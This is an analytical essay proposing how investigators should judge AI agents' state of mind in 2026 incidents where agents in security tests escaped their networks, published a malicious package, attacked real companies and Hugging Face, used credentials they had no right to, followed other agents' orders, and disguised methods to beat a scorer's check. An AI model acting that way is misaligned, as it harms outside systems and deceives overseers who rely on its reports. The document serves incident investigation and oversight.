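| **Recklessness** | The agent raised the risk unprompted before it acted. A second kind of evidence agrees, such as answers from copies interrupted at about the same point. |
| **Knowledge** | The agent treated the fact as settled, and a check that does not rely on self-report agrees. |
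| **Purpose** | The evidence meets the requirements for knowledge. In addition, copies stop choosing the act when investigators remove the guard and leave everything else as it was. |

No level rests on the chain of thought alone, because a sincere report and a rationalisation can read the same.

To test whether an agent knew it lacked permission, investigators can tell copies of it that the owner has given permission and see whether they act differently. An agent that knows it lacks permission and doesn't care will go ahead either way, so investigators should also look at the conduct around the act, for example whether copies that have permission stop disguising what they do. Readings of a model's internal activity could also serve as a check, but only if the same tool gives a different reading for a model that is reasoning honestly.

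The test for purpose is easiest to see in the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators could tell copies of the agents that Hugging Face has agreed to the attack. If the copies attack just as often, the original agents were not attacking in order to get past Hugging Face's refusal. Investigators could instead tell the copies that the scorer looks only at the flag. If copies that already have the flag submit it and stop, the originals were attacking in order to beat the scorer's check. That would count as purpose, even though the agents had no aim beyond passing the evaluation.

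Confidence depends on how many independent kinds of evidence agree and on whether anyone has tested the main rival explanation. It is high if two kinds agree and the rival has failed a test, moderate if two kinds agree but a serious rival remains, and low for anything weaker. When confidence about the agent's state of mind is low, the report lists the proposed view as a hypothesis and gives "undetermined" as the finding. The agent's written reasoning and its later answers are both self-report, so the two together can't raise confidence above moderate.

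The report also has to list which rival explanations investigators have tested and which they have not. In Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.7, the agent was attacking the real company when it found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for "capture the flag"), which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. Such an account would be persuasive to an agent looking for signs that the site belonged to the exercise. Investigators could test this explanation by deleting the accounts from the transcript and resampling, but Anthropic reports no such test, so the explanation should probably be listed as untested.

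### Wording for a first report and a full report

Early reports are often wrong because of a single verb. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed the package registry it was using to be part of the simulation". At that point, the company had evidence only that Claude "wrote that the registry was part of the simulation", and that wording would have needed no correction in September.

AISI was more careful a week after it discovered its own incident, and wrote that its analysis of what the agent had understood presented "a mixed picture". It could still rule out a sandbox escape, because that depends on the route the agent took. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI's technical report also listed five factors that may have contributed, which is a sensible way to name causes before testing them. But AISI went too far when it wrote that deception "emerged as a by-product of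 pursuing the task", because this is a finding about motive and AISI had not finished the analysis that might have supported it.

Headlines may exaggerate even a carefully worded report. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI's phrase "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" under a headline that includes the words "a heap of deception". A plain statement that investigators have made no finding is harder to exaggerate than a hedged statement.

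For the Mythos 5 incident, a first report written within days could have read:

> During a security exercise, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The test machines had an internet connection, though we and our contractor believed they did not. Our prompt told the agent that it had no internet access and did not list the systems in scope. The agent repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. It also wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. We have not established what it believed, so we make no finding on whether it acted by mistake. We have kept the full transcript and a copy of the model, and we have stopped similar tests. We will report on the agent's state of mind within three months.

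The full report could then say:

> A misconfiguration left the way out of the test network open (high confidence), and the agent got past the registry's checks on automated sign-ups (high confidence). Around the time it settled on its plan, the agent was aware of a serious risk to real systems and went ahead (recklessness, moderate confidence). It raised the risk unprompted, and copies of the agent that we questioned at about the same point usually acknowledged it. We could not determine whether the agent was still aware of the risk when it published the package, and we cannot rule out that it had convinced itself otherwise by then. We also tested whether the agent would have stopped if the internet had looked more real, and copies carried on until a tool output stated outright that the host was live. We have not tested whether a list of permitted systems in the original prompt would have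 prevented the plan.

The full report does not contradict the first one. A developer that follows this pattern can meet a short legal deadline and still revise its conclusions about the agent.

### The 2026 incidents under the standard

The table applies the standard to the published evidence, with confidence in brackets.

| Incident | How the route came to exist | State of mind | Undetermined or untested |
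|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5, malicious package** | Way out: guard believed in place but missing (high). Way in: guards defeated (high). | Recklessness about harm to real systems around the time it settled on the plan (moderate) | Whether it still saw the risk when it published |
| **Opus 4.7, real company** | Way out: guard believed in place but missing (high). Way in: some guards missing, others defeated (moderate). | Knowledge that the company was real (moderate). Negligence about permission (moderate). | Whether traces of other agents made the site look like part of the exercise. Three of the four runs had less study. |
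| **Internal research model** | Way out: guard believed in place but missing (high). Way in: guards defeated (moderate). | Negligence in taking the internet for a replica (moderate). It stopped after recognising a real company. | Whether mixed evidence made this an honest mistake |
| **Early Opus 4.6** | Way out: guard believed in place but missing (high). Way in: guard defeated with a password the agent found (moderate). | Undetermined | Whether this was a mistake, negligence or recklessness |
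| **OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face** | Way out and way in: guards defeated (high) | Knowledge that the attack was outside the task, for agents that wrote this (moderate) | The state of mind of most of the roughly 700 attackers. Whether they acted with the purpose of defeating the scorer's check. |
| **AISI's cyber exercise** | Way out: opened on purpose, with no instruction to leave real people alone (high). Way in: some platform restrictions defeated (high). | Recklessness about acting on a real platform, in Mythos 5's main run (moderate) | Whether it took the developers for real people. What GPT-5.6 Sol understood in its one run. |

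The research model's entry could still change from negligence to mistake. A well-known public storage site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast, which did point to a simulation. Fresh copies of the model judged that most of the evidence pointed to the real internet, but they saw each piece separately, and a few strong signs of a simulation might reasonably outweigh many weak signs of the real internet.

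Anthropic's own table for three of these incidents uses colours from red to green to rate how worrying each kind of behaviour was. Anthropic rated Opus 4.7 green for accepting that its surroundings were real, because this showed clear perception. But it also means the agent did not have the excuse of thinking it was in a simulation. A single colour cannot show both, which is a reason to report what the agent knew separately from how worrying its conduct was.

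#### OpenAI's agents

Some of OpenAI's agents left the plainest admissions in any of the incidents, but nobody can rerun the model behind about 95% of them. The agents' written statements that Hugging Face was out of scope are self-reports. A finding that the agents knew this therefore depends on what they did.

Agents looked for ways to disguise their methods from the scorer, which showed that they knew those methods broke the test's rules. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that had a key it could have used to restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. The agent wrote that doing so was outside its task and posed huge ethical risks. As far as the investigators know, it never did either, although it kept using credentials it had no right to. Its restraint is some evidence that it meant what it wrote.

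The main untested alternative explanation is that agents mistook one another's orders for permission. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators analysed, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour among their reasons. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents' training in teamwork might explain this. An agent could know that its user had not authorised the attack and still think that a coordinator's order carried some authority. Confidence is moderate because this possibility remains open.

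The agents' purpose is still a hypothesis. Agents that already had the right flag kept attacking to learn how to disguise its source, which comes close to the test described above. But nobody has rerun the agents after changing what they believed about the scorer. Investigators could start with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still in use and produced 122 of the transcripts that OpenAI supplied for the last visit.

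#### The early version of Opus 4.6

The evidence about the agent that tried eight times to abandon its task does not meet the minimum for a verdict of "mistake", even though that verdict seems natural and this agent attracts the most sympathy.

In its September assessment, Anthropic quotes conflicting reasoning from the agent about whether the machines it found were part of its exercise. At action 904, the agent wrote that some of them were probably not part of its challenge and might be unrelated cloud machines. Seven actions later, it asked itself whether an address belonged to just another random server, and whether it could connect using a credential it had captured. At action 1,271, it noticed that all the machines on one network had started at the same time, and inferred that they belonged to the exercise.

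It is unclear from the published account whether the agent attacked a machine it had called unrelated or one from the group that had started together. In the first case, its early remarks would be evidence of recklessness. In the second, it had a reason for its belief, though perhaps a poor one. Anthropic did not resample this run because it preferred to spend the effort on newer models. Showing copies of the agent the same outputs in isolation, and replaying the run with a working stop command, would probably be enough to replace "undetermined" with a finding.

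### Objections to the standard

Investigations like these take a long time. Anthropic published its full assessment almost six weeks after its first report, and even then it had only a preliminary view of the fourth incident. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR's approach is to log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth. The proposed standard suits this approach because a developer would classify the route every time but could leave the state of mind undetermined when little harm resulted.

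The basic experiments are also cheaper than they sound, because large effects need few samples. Suppose an investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting a change in how often an agent attacks, at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate is *p*₁ without an edit and *p*₂ with it, the number of replays needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

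Detecting a fall from 70% to 25%, similar to the banner's effect on Opus 4.7, would take about 16 replays. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350, but such a small effect would seldom change the verdict.

Some incidents can't be replayed. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with access to a user's computer that changed the system so badly the machine stopped working. If nobody kept the transcript, investigators can't rerun the agent from the point where it made its decision. They may still be able to use other logs to establish the route it took, and some conduct, such as deleting a warning, can reveal a lot without an experiment. But they can't establish the agent's purpose without a counterfactual test, and they should say so in the report.

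Once a model has been withdrawn, investigators can test it only if its developer allows it. OpenAI had good reason to withdraw its research model, but a developer could also withdraw a model to avoid an unwelcome finding. Developers should therefore keep a sealed copy of any model involved in a serious incident and let investigators run it under security controls. The replays need no internet connection, since another model can simulate the tool outputs, as in Anthropic's experiments. If the developer refuses, the report should record the refusal and state that the test was not run, without counting this in the agent's favour.

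Developers and their contractors also have a stake in the verdict. A contractor that set up a faulty network would rather blame a reckless model, while the model's developer might prefer to blame the network. AISI was in a similar position when it investigated its own exercise. The NTSB handles this by letting manufacturers and airlines supply facts and experts while its own staff write the analysis. Similarly, a developer could publish the route and the raw evidence, but an outside investigator would have to confirm any finding about the agent's state of mind, including a finding that it acted by mistake.

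Even without reaching a verdict, an outside reviewer can usefully check whether a report supports its conclusion. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, which had access to non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. A reviewer could likewise check whether an incident report supports its claim that an agent "believed" something.

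The most serious worry is that a high standard of evidence will excuse dangerous agents. If a capable agent hides its motives well, the evidence might never be enough for a finding of knowledge, and a developer could present a string of "undetermined" findings as a clean record. Requiring minimum evidence for a finding of "mistake" partly prevents this, because a developer can't clear its model just by pointing to the lack of proof against it. Nobody should wait for a finding about intent before acting to prevent the next incident.

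### The lower bar for precautions

A precaution is worth taking when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the precaution will prevent another incident, *L* the loss from that incident and *C* the cost of the precaution. The developer should act when *p* × *L* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that another intrusion would cause a loss of 100 units, pausing a set of tests a loss of 1, and retraining the model a loss of 30. Pausing is then justified by a 1% chance of preventing the intrusion, and retraining by a 30% chance. The probability needed to justify a response depends on the stakes, but the standard for calling an act "knowing" should stay fixed so that the word means the same in every report.

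Developers already act on weaker evidence than they would need for a verdict. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations before it had identified all three incidents. On 31 August, it announced a month's worth of safety changes while it was still analysing the agents' conduct. AISI cut off internal access to its most capable models after its security alert, before it knew what the agent had understood.

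The right precaution still depends partly on the agent's state of mind, so the developer should plan for the worst state of mind that is reasonably likely given the evidence. For a model that behaved like the early Opus 4.6, that would mean a working stop command, a clear list of permitted systems, and a network that stays closed even if the agent ignores both.
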